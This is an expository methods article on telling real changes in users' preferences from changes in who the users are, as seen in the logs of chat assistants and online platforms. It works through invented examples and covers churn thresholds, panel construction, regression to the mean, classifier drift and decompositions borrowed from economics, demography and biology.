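# Telling changes in users' preferences from changes in who the users are, using interaction logs

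## How an average can shift when no user changes

An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what people did on an online service, such as the messages they sent, the items they chose and the ratings they gave. Chat assistants, recommender systems and discussion platforms all keep such logs, and researchers and companies mostly publish averages from them. They might report, for example, that the average chatbot message is more likely to be personal than it was a year ago, or that the average forum comment is further from the political centre. These averages may shift even if no user has changed, because the people behind the first average are often not the people behind the second, though readers tend to assume that the users changed.

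Such figures are now common for AI assistants. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Daily messages rose from 451 million to 2,627 million over the same year, so most of the messages in the second average had no counterpart in the first. In its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, rose from 35% in November 2025 to 42% three months later.

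*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later work with the same main title as the first, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The personal share of conversations has climbed steadily in all four countries since June 2023. Work made up only 18.5% of conversations in the Indian sample, compared with the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues reported for the world. According to the later paper, this gap is consistent with the Indian sample being younger and including more students. Readers are unlikely to mistake the gap for people losing interest in work, but they can easily forget that a difference in users could also explain a gap between two numbers from the same service a year apart.

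The change between two periods in such an average, over all active users or over all messages, is an aggregate shift.

### A logged choice is not yet a preference

To compute an average, an analyst needs a preference measure, a number computed from a user's logged behaviour that stands in for a preference. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sampled message was likely to be part of someone's work, using the ten messages before it as context. They checked the model's judgments against human ones on a public set of conversations. They note that they "never directly observe the ground truth" because their categories concern what the user intended.

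Even if a classifier labelled every request correctly, the logs would not fully reveal users' preferences, because people choose from what a service shows them. Image and other media requests on ChatGPT spiked in April 2025, just after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Those features are a more likely explanation than a sudden change in many people's taste for images. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, make the same point about sites with personalised recommendations, whose logs mix what users wanted with what an algorithm steered them to. They chose to study Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, partly because it had done little of that steering.

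Sometimes users move an activity to a product that the log doesn't cover. Anthropic reports that coding has been migrating from Claude.ai to its interface for developers. If a programmer makes that move but still asks Claude.ai what to cook, the personal share of her Claude.ai use will rise even though her preferences haven't changed. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a running sample of ChatGPT messages since July 2024, excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

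A category's share of messages can also fall even when its use does not. Work messages on ChatGPT more than tripled in the year in which their share fell from 47% to 27%. If a user who sent 30 personal messages out of 100 now sends 60 out of 130, the personal share has risen from 0.30 to 0.46, though the user sends as many work messages as before. A logged choice is evidence of a preference, sometimes good evidence, but an analyst who finds a change in the measure still has to ask what else about the service changed.

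### Four sources of an aggregate shift

Suppose the measure is sound. Every average of this sort then has the form

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is each user's own value and w is the weight that user carries. The weights add up to one. If the analyst averages over users, everybody active carries the same weight, and if she averages over messages, a user's weight is his share of all messages sent. M can move because the x's moved or because the w's did.

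Within-user change means that the same person, measured twice, comes out different. It can be surprisingly rare. Waller and Anderson scored Reddit's communities from left to right and followed political commenters from 2012 to 2018. The share of political activity in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016. When they compared the same users twelve months apart, the fraction who had moved at least one standard deviation towards the extremes was between 1.9% and 3.3% before 2016, and 11.3% at its peak. They attribute the 2016 jump disproportionately to new and newly political users. Every active group of users polarized somewhat that year, so newcomers don't explain the whole jump, but it would be mostly wrong to attribute it to ordinary Redditors drifting to the fringes.

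An average can shift because users leave or arrive. When a user leaves, their weight in the average drops to zero. If their value was below the average, the average rises even though no one else has changed. New users bring their own values into the average. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the rise in personal conversations on Claude.ai, where sign-ups increased from about February and brought in more casual users. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. Anthropic cautions that early adopters selected themselves and that the comparison leaves out people who signed up a year ago and then quit.

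The third way is easier to miss because the users stay the same. Some become more active than others, and so gain weight in an average over messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after sign-up than when they joined. Because this growth is uneven, it changes the weights, which would stay the same if everyone's use grew by the same factor. Suppose 500 people send messages that are 30% personal, another 500 send messages that are 60% personal, and all are equally active. The personal share of all messages is 0.45. If the second group doubles its messages and keeps the same mix, the share rises to 0.50, though nobody has joined, left or changed the mix of what they send. An average over users would have stayed at 0.45, which is one reason to check whether a published figure averages over messages or users.

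Compositional change consists of departures, arrivals and uneven growth in activity. Whether a change counts as compositional or within-user depends on the analyst's definitions. The "newly political" users on Reddit, for example, include people who had commented there for years on other things before taking up politics. They count as arrivals when the measure covers only political comments, but their shift would be within-user change if the measure were how much people talk about politics.

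In practice, changes in who the users are also mix with changes within users. Over three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations while personal use rose by seven points, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks. A student on holiday may drop out of the sample, which changes who the users are, or may stay and ask only about films, which is a within-user change that will reverse when term starts. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the published shares.

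### A service where every returning user moves down

In an invented example, a chat service has 1,000 users in month 1. The share of messages that are personal is 0.30 for each of the 500 work-oriented users and 0.60 for each of the 500 casual users. Before month 2, 200 work-oriented users and 50 casual users leave, and 250 new users join, each with a share of 0.72. The share falls by 0.02 for every user who stays.

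| Group | Users in month 1 | Personal share in month 1 | Users in month 2 | Personal share in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-oriented, stayed | 300 | 0.30 | 300 | 0.28 |
| Casual, stayed | 450 | 0.60 | 450 | 0.58 |
| Work-oriented, left | 200 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Casual, left | 50 | 0.60 | – | – |
| New | – | – | 250 | 0.72 |
| All active users | 1,000 | 0.45 | 1,000 | 0.525 |

This average counts each active user once, however much they use the service. In month 1 it is (500 × 0.30 + 500 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.45, and in month 2 it is (300 × 0.28 + 450 × 0.58 + 250 × 0.72) / 1,000 = 0.525. The average personal share rose by 0.075, although the share fell for every user active in both months. The number of users is the same in both months, so a dashboard that showed only total users and the average share would not reveal the turnover. Someone looking at it would probably conclude that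 users are becoming more personal with the assistant, when all 750 users for whom the log has any evidence of change became less so.

Reversals like this are examples of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in pooled data differs from, or even runs opposite to, the association within subgroups (Lerman, 2017, *Computational Social Scientist Beware*). The paradox can occur without any error in the data when subgroups have different averages and the mix of subgroups changes over time. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) documents an example on Reddit, where average comment length fell over periods in which it rose within each yearly cohort of users.

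Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, prove that both conditions are necessary. They split the slope of the pooled trend into two terms, one for the trend within groups and one for the change in the mix of groups. The second term is zero if the mix stays the same or the groups do not differ. The invented service meets both conditions, since the people who left were mostly at 0.30 and their replacements were at 0.72.

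Splitting the data into groups works only if the groups are the right ones. Suppose the analyst sorts users by type and puts the newcomers under "casual", as their messages would suggest. The average for work-oriented users then falls from 0.30 to 0.28, while the average for casual users rises from 0.60 to 0.63 because 250 newcomers averaging 0.72 have joined 450 users averaging 0.58. She would wrongly conclude that casual users are becoming more personal, when the mix of users within that group has changed. Only a comparison of the same individual users over time gets the sign of the change right for both types.

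### Whose change is in question

Both −0.02 and 0.075 are correct, but they describe different populations. Before choosing a method, the analyst has to decide which population's change she wants to measure, and there are three serious candidates.

One is the current user base, whoever happens to be in it. A team forecasting next month's traffic wants this one. If each user sends 100 messages, month 2 brings 52,500 personal messages out of 100,000. A forecaster who took the starting average of 0.45 and subtracted the 0.02 by which returning users fell would plan for 43,000. Computers serve the messages that arrive, and it makes no difference to them whether an old user or a new one sent them. (A careful forecaster will also want to know who is likely to leave and join next, but the place to start is 0.525.)

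Some decisions depend only on the users who stayed. Suppose the service personalises its answers using a profile of each user's interests, and its staff need to decide whether the profiles from month 1 are out of date. Newcomers have no month 1 profile, and the service no longer needs the profiles of users who left, so the relevant figure is the change among the 750 returning users, whose average fell by 0.02.

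The remaining candidate is everyone present at the start, had nobody left. A claim that a service changed people is about this population. If an assistant alters what its users want, it also affects those who later quit, and some may quit because of it. In the example, measuring only the stayers leaves out 250 of the original thousand users. If those 250 would also have fallen by 0.02, the average for all thousand would have gone from 0.45 to 0.43. The log cannot confirm that assumption because it has no data on the leavers after they quit. Even a reliable figure for all thousand would not establish that the service caused the change, since the same people might have changed without it.

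Medical statisticians have long faced this choice in studies whose subjects die or stop attending. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* (Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman, 2017) uses a study of Swedish twins who were at least 80 when they joined and had their lung function measured every two years. Death left 24% of the outcomes missing, and dropout another 27%. A model that in effect fills in values for everyone who is gone, and so describes all the twins who joined, shows lung function falling faster than a plain average, which describes only those still attending. The two differ because twins with weak lungs died or dropped out sooner.

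*Linear Increments with Non‐monotone Missing Data and Measurement Error* describes a disagreement among statisticians about whether to estimate outcomes for an imaginary cohort that nobody leaves. Some defend the approach because it can compare treatments more fairly when one of them keeps sicker patients alive. Others consider it generally inappropriate because patients who have died have no lung function to estimate. *Accommodating informative dropout and death* makes an exception for outcomes that remain well defined after death, such as medical costs.

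Someone who has quit a chat service still has preferences, and may be expressing them to a competitor's assistant. But she no longer has a personal share on this service, so the third population requires a guess about what she would have typed had she stayed. That seems a reasonable thing to ask about, unlike the lung function of someone who has died, but the answer remains a guess until someone finds evidence for it.

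Comparing the users who are still present can mislead when the question is about effects. *Long-term memory effects of an incremental blood pressure intervention* describes comparisons among survivors as useful for prognosis, but notes that they often compare different underlying populations, because a treatment can change who survives. The same holds for a redesign of a chat service. If the new version drives away people who came to work, the users active under it will, on average, use the service more for personal purposes than those active under the old one, even if the redesign changed nobody's habits. The team needs to know that difference for the traffic forecast, but it is very weak evidence that the redesign changed people.

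## Building a record of each user from the logs

To compare stayers, leavers and entrants, an analyst needs a user panel, a table with one row per user per period. A raw log has one row per event, with a time, an account and a message. To convert the log into a panel, the analyst must decide which events belong to the same person, what to enter for a month in which that person did nothing, how long a user must be inactive to count as having left, and how to label the messages. Any of these decisions can make a false shift appear in the data or hide a real one.

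The panel for the invented chat service has 2,500 rows, because each of the 1,000 original users and 250 newcomers has a row for each of the two months. Of these, 2,000 contain a personal share. The other 500 are the leavers' second month and the newcomers' first month.

### Which events belong to one person

In *Categorizing User Sessions at Pinterest*, Bandari, Xiang and Leskovec (2017) prepare logs from a content-sharing site with over 150 million monthly users. They assign each event to a user, remove spam and bots, and discard events that the application triggered automatically. They then split each user's events into sessions at long pauses, using a minimum pause length based on the usual pauses on each type of device. Removing bots matters a great deal when averaging over messages, because a single script can send more messages than thousands of people do.

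One person can appear in the logs as several users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues count logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, and they expect the total to exceed the number of people. Someone with two email addresses counts twice, as does a logged-out user who clears their cookies and comes back.

A mismatch between accounts and people is a minor problem in a headcount, but in a panel it can make one kind of change look like the other. Suppose a man's use drifts from work to personal matters, and he opens a new account along the way. The panel shows a work-oriented user leaving and a casual user joining, so a change within one user looks like a change in who the users are. A shared account can cause the opposite error. If a mother lets her son use her account for his own questions, the personal share of its use may rise from 0.30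 to 0.60, and the panel shows one user changing when a second person has arrived. Analysts can rarely fix this fully, but they can check whether a result holds without the accounts that look shared, such as those in use on several devices at once.

Logged-out use can also make people seem to arrive or leave when they haven't. ChatGPT has been open to people without an account since April 2024, but the data available to Chatterji and colleagues included logged-out messages only from March 2025, so they excluded all of them. If they had kept these messages, a group that had been there for eleven months would have seemed to arrive all at once. But with these messages excluded, a regular user who stops logging in but keeps asking questions will seem to have left.

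### Empty months and deleted accounts

A user who was absent in a month still needs a row for it. The row's message count is zero, but its personal share is missing, because a share of zero messages is undefined. Entering 0 for the share is an easy mistake, and it has a large effect in the invented service. If an analyst does this for the 250 leavers in month 2, the average share for the original thousand users falls by 0.105, from 0.45 to 0.345, while the average among those who stayed falls by only 0.02.

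Dropping the empty rows is the more common mistake, because a query that groups events by user and month returns no row for a month when a user had no events. Someone who was away in March then looks the same in the table as someone who hadn't signed up yet, unless every row includes the user's sign-up date.

When people delete their accounts, a service may erase their history, and researchers often exclude such accounts, as Chatterji and colleagues did with deactivated ones. Either way, the panel loses these people's data even for months when they were active. In the extreme case, all 250 leavers of the invented service delete their accounts before anyone builds the panel. Month 1 then has 750 users with an average of 0.48, instead of 1,000 with an average of 0.45. The aggregate shift shrinks from 0.075 to 0.045, and the panel shows no users leaving.

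An analyst can easily check for missing accounts by recomputing an old month's figure from today's tables and comparing it with the figure recorded at the time. If the two differ and nobody has changed the measure, accounts have probably gone missing. It is better to compute each month's totals when the month ends and store them, which does not require keeping anyone's messages.

### How long a silence counts as leaving

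Users rarely announce that they have left a free chat service, so analysts have to infer churn from inactivity and choose how long a user must be inactive to count as having left. Published thresholds vary widely. *Early Churn Prediction from Large Scale User-Product Interaction Time Series* (2023) uses one week for a fantasy-sports platform. For shops, *ChurnNet* (2026) lists fixed windows of 3, 6 and 12 months, as well as thresholds that scale with each customer's usual gap between purchases.

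Calendar months are also windows, but uneven ones. A user who writes on 2 January and next on 28 February counts as active in both months despite the 57-day gap. A user who writes on 31 January and next on 1 March counts as absent in February, though the gap is only 29 days. *ChOracle* (2019) objects to such windows because a user who leaves at the start of one gets the same label as a user who leaves near its end.

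An analyst can use the data to choose how many days of inactivity count as leaving. *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* (2019) tests every window from 3 to 90 days for the game Age of Ishtaria, and records what share of the players counted as gone came back and what share of sales came from them. Keeping the first share below 5% and the second below 1% required a window of 13 days without a login for all paying players, and 9 days for the top spenders. When absence was measured by purchases instead of logins, the window for top spenders was 50 days. A player can stop buying but keep playing, so an analyst needs to define absence by the same activity that the preference measure covers.

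*User Engagement in Mobile Health Applications* (Olaniyi, Fernández del Río and colleagues, 2022) compares four definitions of when a user has left. It uses a log from the Safe Delivery App, a training tool for birth attendants, covering 58,195 users from January 2018 to August 2021, 95% of them in India and the rest in Ethiopia. The baseline definition classes users as gone after a set time without a login. That time is the shortest for which fewer than 30% of them logged in again and the later activity of those who returned, such as connection time and tests passed, was less than 10% of the total. The other three definitions treat the time since a user's last login as suspicious when it is longer than 90% of the gaps in a comparison set: all past gaps between logins in the same country, the current gaps of that country's users on the last day of the log, or the user's own past gaps.

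| Rule for classing a user as gone | Ethiopia, days without login | India, days without login |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: few users return afterwards | 74 | 64 |
| Longer than 90% of the country's past gaps | 29 | 31 |
| Unusual among the country's users on the last day | 20 | 52 |
| Longer than 90% of the user's own past gaps (average) | 20 | 19 |

For India, the answer ranges from 19 to 64 days on the same data. The averages in the last row also hide large differences between users. One user logged in so often and so steadily that an absence of 6 days was already unusual for her. Another logged in irregularly, with absences of up to six months. His threshold was 29 days, so a 30-day window suits him but is five times too long for her.

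The definitions also classify some individual users differently. The baseline classed 18 users as gone, but 12 of them were still within their own normal rhythm. This shows that such users exist, but the proportion is unreliable because the comparison covers only about 257 users and because Olaniyi and colleagues do not explain how these relate to the 58,195.

Counting users as having left after 30 days without a visit can distort comparisons of preferences, because how often people visit may be related to what they ask. Someone who uses an assistant only twice a year, to plan holidays, would count as having left. If many infrequent users are like that, the users counted as having left will seem to make more personal requests than those who stayed, even though nobody has left. A threshold fitted to each user's usual gap between visits avoids this, but it needs enough past visits to estimate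 that gap, which new users don't have.

Much of the churn literature is about detecting departures early, so that a company can win people back. Olaniyi and colleagues consider their baseline the most robust way to identify users who will not return, but too slow to act on, since most will have lost interest after two months. An analyst studying last year's preferences doesn't need early warning, so she can use a long fixed window. She should repeat the analysis with a shorter window and a longer one, and treat the result as unsettled if its sign depends on the choice.

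A long window still leaves two groups who fit badly. The first is people who return. In India, the app's users seemed to learn in bursts with long pauses between them, much as students might vanish from a chat service over the summer. In a comparison of two months, a returning user looks like an entrant, and again the sign-up date tells the two apart. Returners are worth marking because the panel holds their behaviour before and after a gap, which is as close as a log gets to showing what absent people are like. (They are the absent people who came back, of course, and the rest may differ.)

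The second group is everyone who was active near the end of the log. With a 30-day window, a user who last wrote 12 days before the log stops can't yet be classed as a stayer or a leaver. Statisticians call such a case censored. Survival analysis, a family of methods for studying the time until an event, can still use the fact that the user stayed at least until they last wrote. Olaniyi and colleagues used it with a 31-day window to estimate a median user lifetime of 410 days in India and 792 in Ethiopia, even though many users were still active.

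Recent leavers have also had less time to come back. Researchers who studied two months of data from Age of Ishtaria expected the share of false churners to rise with a longer log. If an analyst in December counts everyone who hasn't returned as gone, January's leavers have had most of a year to return and November's only a few weeks. Churn will therefore seem to rise towards the end of any log. She can prevent this by giving each month's leavers the same follow-up period, say 60 days, and waiting until it ends before classifying them.

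### Users with few messages

A personal share computed from five messages can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. If each message is personal with probability p, independently of the others, the share from n messages has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose 30% of a work-oriented user's messages are personal (p = 0.30). The standard error of her estimated share is then 0.20 with five messages and 0.05 with a hundred. About one time in six, three or more of her five messages will be personal, and she will look like a casual user. Real messages come in conversations on one subject, which makes the estimate noisier still.

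The usual response is to drop people with little activity. A later Anthropic Economic Index report, which links a survey to usage data, excluded respondents with fewer than five sessions "to reduce sampling noise". That is reasonable for a study of one short period, and the report acknowledges that this excludes infrequent users. In a study of change, the same filter disproportionately keeps users who stayed longer. Suppose two people each send 10 messages a month, one for six months and the other for two before quitting. A rule that requires 30 messages over the half-year keeps the first and drops the second, though they were equally active before the second quit.

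*Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (2018) deliberately applied a much stricter filter, keeping only highly loyal players, with large cumulative purchases and many activities in the game, and excluding light and casual ones. Such players seldom churn, according to the paper, so a panel built that way would be nearly useless for studying departures.

A filter is often unnecessary, because noise in individual users' shares mostly cancels in an average. With 500 work-oriented users and five messages from each, the standard error of the group's average is about 0.01. One sample in *How People Use ChatGPT* has at most six messages from each of roughly 130,000 users, which is enough to compare occupations but too few to tell whether a particular user changed. If a filter is unavoidable, it should depend only on the first period, when users who later left and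 users who stayed had the same chance to pass it.

But if the analyst selects users for an extreme value in the first period, their habits can appear to change when they haven't. Suppose the invented service labels only ten messages per user each month, and nobody's habits change. Casual users' true share of personal messages is 0.60, but by luck about 84 of the 500 will have eight or more among their ten. These 84 average 0.83 that month. The next month, without the same luck, they average 0.60.

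An analyst who followed the service's "heavily personal" users would report a fall of 0.23 in a group where nobody changed. That is more than ten times the real fall of 0.02 in the original example. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Users picked for an unusually low share will likewise appear to become more personal, and an analyst who looks at both groups may conclude that people's interests are converging.

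Selecting people on some messages and measuring them on others fixes this. If the analyst labels twenty messages from month 1, she can use ten to choose the group and the other ten to measure its starting value, which will then average about 0.60. This removes the bias caused by chance in which messages were labeled. The group may still include users in a temporary phase, such as a month spent planning a wedding, whose personal share would fall anyway. Choosing the group from an earlier month helps if the phase was short.

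### Keeping the measurement the same

A change of classifier can shift the measured share of personal messages as much as a real change in users' behavior. Suppose the true share stays at 0.45. The old classifier correctly labels 90% of personal messages and mislabels 10% of work messages as personal, so it gives a share of 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.46. A new one correctly labels 95% of personal messages but mislabels 20% of work messages, so it gives 0.54. Switching classifiers therefore raises the measured share by almost 0.08, slightly more than the aggregate shift in the invented service.

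So the same classifier, with identically worded instructions, has to label the whole period. Chatterji and colleagues did this, running the same model over messages from May 2024 onwards. A fixed classifier still makes errors, but if its error rates stay constant, the errors only make a change look smaller. With the old classifier above, a true rise of 0.10 appears as 0.08, because the measured rise is the true rise multiplied by 0.90 − 0.10.

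The error rates may change when the mix of users changes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation in a sample. They tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection that leans towards casual and creative use. Some questions that performed well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The same could happen within one service if casual users replace programmers. Anthropic adds that such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Where users have agreed to share conversations, checking a few hundred from each period by hand is worthwhile.

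The way events are logged also changes over time. At Pinterest, Bandari and colleagues found that resizing an element on the screen could change how often an event fired, even when what people wanted hadn't changed. Their method also gave rare events more weight, so a feature being tested on a few users could distort the categories for everybody. They based their classifier on a small set of basic actions, kept the rarity weights fixed between retrainings, and usually recomputed the old data when they updated the model. An analyst who can't recompute the old data should at least mark the date of every logging change on the chart and be suspicious of any jump on those dates.

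Sampling rates can change over time. Chatterji and colleagues drew their messages from a table that was itself sampled at a varying rate, so they had to reweight it to match total message volumes. The mix of weekdays and weekends in a period can also affect the results. Anthropic's later Economic Index report found that the share of personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If traffic were equal every day, that share would be about one point higher in a 30-day month with ten weekend days than in one with eight. Periods made of whole weeks avoid this problem.

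### When nobody may follow individuals

To build these records, the analyst must be able to recognise returning users, which privacy rules often prevent. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that each study in the pilot drew its own random sample from its own time window. Anthropic concluded partly from this that combining studies would not help anyone identify a person, and it would revisit that conclusion if it ever supported research that follows users over time. The appendix tests each release against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. No combination of attributes must be unique to one person, nobody must be able to match the data to other information about that person, and the data must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. A panel with a separate row for each user would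 have difficulty meeting the first criterion, since a year of somebody's monthly habits is likely to be unique.

The usual substitute for a record of each user is repeated independent samples, which give good averages for each period but no individual histories. If a service with a million users samples 1% of them each month, each sample contains about 10,000 people, and any two samples share only about 100. A person's absence from the second sample is therefore almost no evidence of whether they left.

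The analyses that samples still allow depend on the details attached to each record. If records include sign-up dates, an analyst can separate newcomers from everyone who joined earlier. She can also compare a sample of people who joined in a given quarter with a sample of that same group taken half a year later, though the two samples may not contain the same people. This comparison over time is impossible with a single sample, like the one week of data behind Anthropic's comparison of old and new users.

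| Later step | User panel | Repeated samples with sign-up dates |
|---|---|---|
| Following a sign-up cohort's average over time | Yes | Yes |
| Separating newcomers from earlier users | Yes | Yes |
| Separating stayers from leavers | Yes | No |
| Comparing each user with their own past | Yes | No |
| Weighting stayers to stand in for similar leavers | Yes | No |

A company can often get around the restriction by building the panel internally and releasing only aggregate figures. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey respondents to their sessions using privacy-preserving methods. Chatterji and colleagues ran their queries on users' occupations under a rule that no result could describe fewer than 100 people. On any large service, the number of stayers, leavers and entrants, with each group's average in each month, would meet the same rule. Outsiders could then check a claim that users had changed,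 without seeing any individual user's data.

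## Splitting the change among users who stay, leave and arrive

An analyst can divide a change in the overall average exactly among users who stayed, left and arrived, given each group's size and its average in each month. Economists have the same problem with firms, because an industry's average productivity can rise when firms improve, when weak firms close or when strong ones open. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) provides a method for firms that works equally well for users.

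Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' average in months 1 and 2, L₁ the leavers' average in month 1 and E₂ the entrants' average in month 2. Leavers make up a fraction l of the users in month 1, and entrants a fraction e of the users in month 2. Month 1 contains only stayers and leavers, and month 2 only stayers and entrants, so the two overall averages are

M₁ = (1 − l)S₁ + lL₁ = S₁ − l(S₁ − L₁)

M₂ = (1 − e)S₂ + eE₂ = S₂ + e(E₂ − S₂).

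Subtracting the first from the second gives

M₂ − M₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + l(S₁ − L₁).

The three parts are the stayers' term, the entry term and the exit term. In the invented chat service, the stayers' average fell from 0.48 to 0.46, the leavers had averaged 0.36, and the entrants averaged 0.72. Leavers and entrants each made up a quarter of their month's users. The shift is therefore

−0.02 + 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.12 = −0.02 + 0.065 + 0.03 = 0.075.

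Deleting people from the table helps show what the terms mean. Without the newcomers, the month 2 average would be 0.46 instead of 0.525, or 0.065 lower. Without the leavers, the month 1 average would have been 0.48 instead of 0.45, or 0.03 higher. The exit term is positive because the people who left were less personal in their use than the people who stayed.

The terms add up to the total change for any numbers, including mislabelled ones, so their adding up is not evidence that the measure is sound. The stayers' term describes only the stayers, and is −0.02 regardless of what the 250 leavers would have done had they stayed.

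The identity also doesn't establish what caused each change. Melitz and Polanec interpret the stayers' term as the change that would have occurred without entry and exit, which holds only if stayers behave the same whoever else is there. That may be roughly true on a chat service, where each person talks to the assistant alone, but on a forum everyone else reads what newcomers write. If angry newcomers make the stayers angrier, that change is counted in the stayers' term even though the newcomers caused it. If the newcomers also drive some existing users to quit, that effect is counted in the exit term.

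### How the benchmark changes the split

The entry term compares newcomers with stayers in the same month, but an analyst can use a different benchmark and still get the correct total. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, prefer to measure every group against the overall average at the start, which is 0.45 in the example. They also describe a method, similar to one Griliches and Regev used for Israeli industry, that uses the midpoint of the starting and ending overall averages, here 0.4875.

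| Benchmark | Stayers | Entry | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers' average in the same month (Melitz and Polanec) | −0.020 | 0.0650 | 0.0300 | 0.075 |
| Overall average in month 1 (Foster and colleagues) | −0.015 | 0.0675 | 0.0225 | 0.075 |
| Midpoint of the two overall averages | −0.015 | 0.0581 | 0.0319 | 0.075 |

The stayers' contribution shrinks from −0.02 to −0.015 in the lower two rows because it is multiplied by the stayers' share of users, 0.75. The other −0.005 is counted under entry and exit.

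The choice of benchmark makes little difference in the example, but it can change the sign of a result. Suppose every user of a service has the same personal share, 0.45 in month 1 and 0.55 in month 2, and a quarter of the users are replaced between the two months. Turnover contributes nothing to the rise, yet using the initial average as the benchmark attributes 0.025 of it to newcomers, even though their share is the same as everyone else's in month 2. Melitz and Polanec use a hypothetical economy of this kind to argue that the older methods overstate the contribution of entry whenever productivity is growing.

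They then show this in Slovenian manufacturing, where value added per worker rose by about 50 log points (a logarithmic measure of percentage growth) between 1995 and 2000. New firms contributed 9.9 points when measured against the initial average, 4.1 against the midpoint, and −2.3 against the surviving firms of the same year. The last figure is negative because new firms in 2000 were less productive than the survivors and so lowered that year's average. From 1995 to 1996, all three methods gave between −2.2 and −2.9, because the benchmarks differed little over a single year.

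Each of the older results is the correct answer to some question, so Melitz and Polanec's description of them as biased seems too strong. Slovenia's new firms of 2000, for example, were more productive than the average firm of 1995. But the stayers' own average is the better benchmark for finding out whether users changed, because it leaves the stayers' term equal to the average change among the people who stayed. The other two methods reduce that change according to the stayers' share of the user base.

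The length of the interval also affects the split. In the American data that Foster and colleagues review, plants that closed accounted for 2% of employment over one year and 28% over ten. Suppose a woman signs up in February and her use becomes steadily more personal until December. In a comparison of January with December, she is an entrant, and her whole drift goes into the entry term. If the analyst adds up eleven monthly splits instead, the same drift goes into the stayers' terms. However, monthly splits count a user who skips every other month as repeatedly leaving and arriving. Anyone publishing a split should therefore give the interval along with the benchmark.

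### Kitagawa's groups and the Price equation

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to different rates within groups and a part due to a different mix of groups. In the usual form, the analyst multiplies each group's change in rate by its average share of the population, and its change in share by its average rate. The method needs no record of individuals, so it is useful when privacy rules forbid one. But the rate part does not measure change within users. If the invented service's newcomers are counted as casual users, the rate part is 0.4 × (−0.02) + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.01, although every returning user's rate fell. The mix part is the other 0.065. Economists use a related method based on regression, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that the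 two methods have the same aim but coincide only in special cases, even though recent papers have begun to combine their names.

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into altered frequencies and altered measurements (Frank and Godsoe, 2020, *The generalized Price equation*). For the thousand original users, the altered frequencies are the departures, which move the average from 0.45 to 0.48, and the altered measurements are the stayers' fall to 0.46. These are exactly the exit term and the stayers' term. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (2024) describes the equation as complete and exact for any closed population, but a chat service is not closed, and the equation leaves out the newcomers' 0.065. Migration causes the same problem in biology, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) extended the equation to cover it in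 *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*.

### When busy users count for more

So far each user has counted once, but the identity also holds for averages over messages if l and e are shares of messages. The stayers' term then reflects both changes within users and changes in how active stayers are relative to each other.

Take the 300 work-oriented users at 0.30 and the 450 casual users at 0.60, and suppose that all of them send equally many messages. Their average is 0.48. If the casual users then double their messages and keep the same mix, it becomes

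(300 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.60) / 1,200 = 0.525.

The average has risen by 0.045 through activity alone. To find this part, the analyst follows each stayer's weight as well as his value. Let wᵢ be user i's share of all the stayers' messages and xᵢ his personal share, with a bar for the average of the two months and Δ for the change between them. Then

stayers' change = Σ w̄ᵢΔxᵢ + Σ x̄ᵢΔwᵢ.

The first sum is within-user change and the second is the activity term. In the example, the casual users' combined weight rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the work-oriented users' combined weight falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The activity term is 0.15 × 0.60 − 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, and within-user change is zero.

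Now suppose every stayer's personal share also falls by 0.02. The stayers' average over messages still rises from 0.48 to 0.505, because changes in activity add 0.045. An analyst who looked only at the stayers' term would report that returning users had become more personal by 0.025, when all 750 of them had become less personal.

Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, give a version for continuous time. The change in a weighted average equals the average of its members' changes plus the covariance between each member's value and the growth rate of its weight. They apply this to the growth rate of the world's population, which is an average of national growth rates weighted by population. Around 1979, national rates were falling by an average of 0.459 per 10,000 a year, but faster-growing countries were becoming a larger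 share of the world's population. This added 0.787, so the world's rate was still rising. The formula is exact only for an instant, so the sums above are safer for comparing two months.

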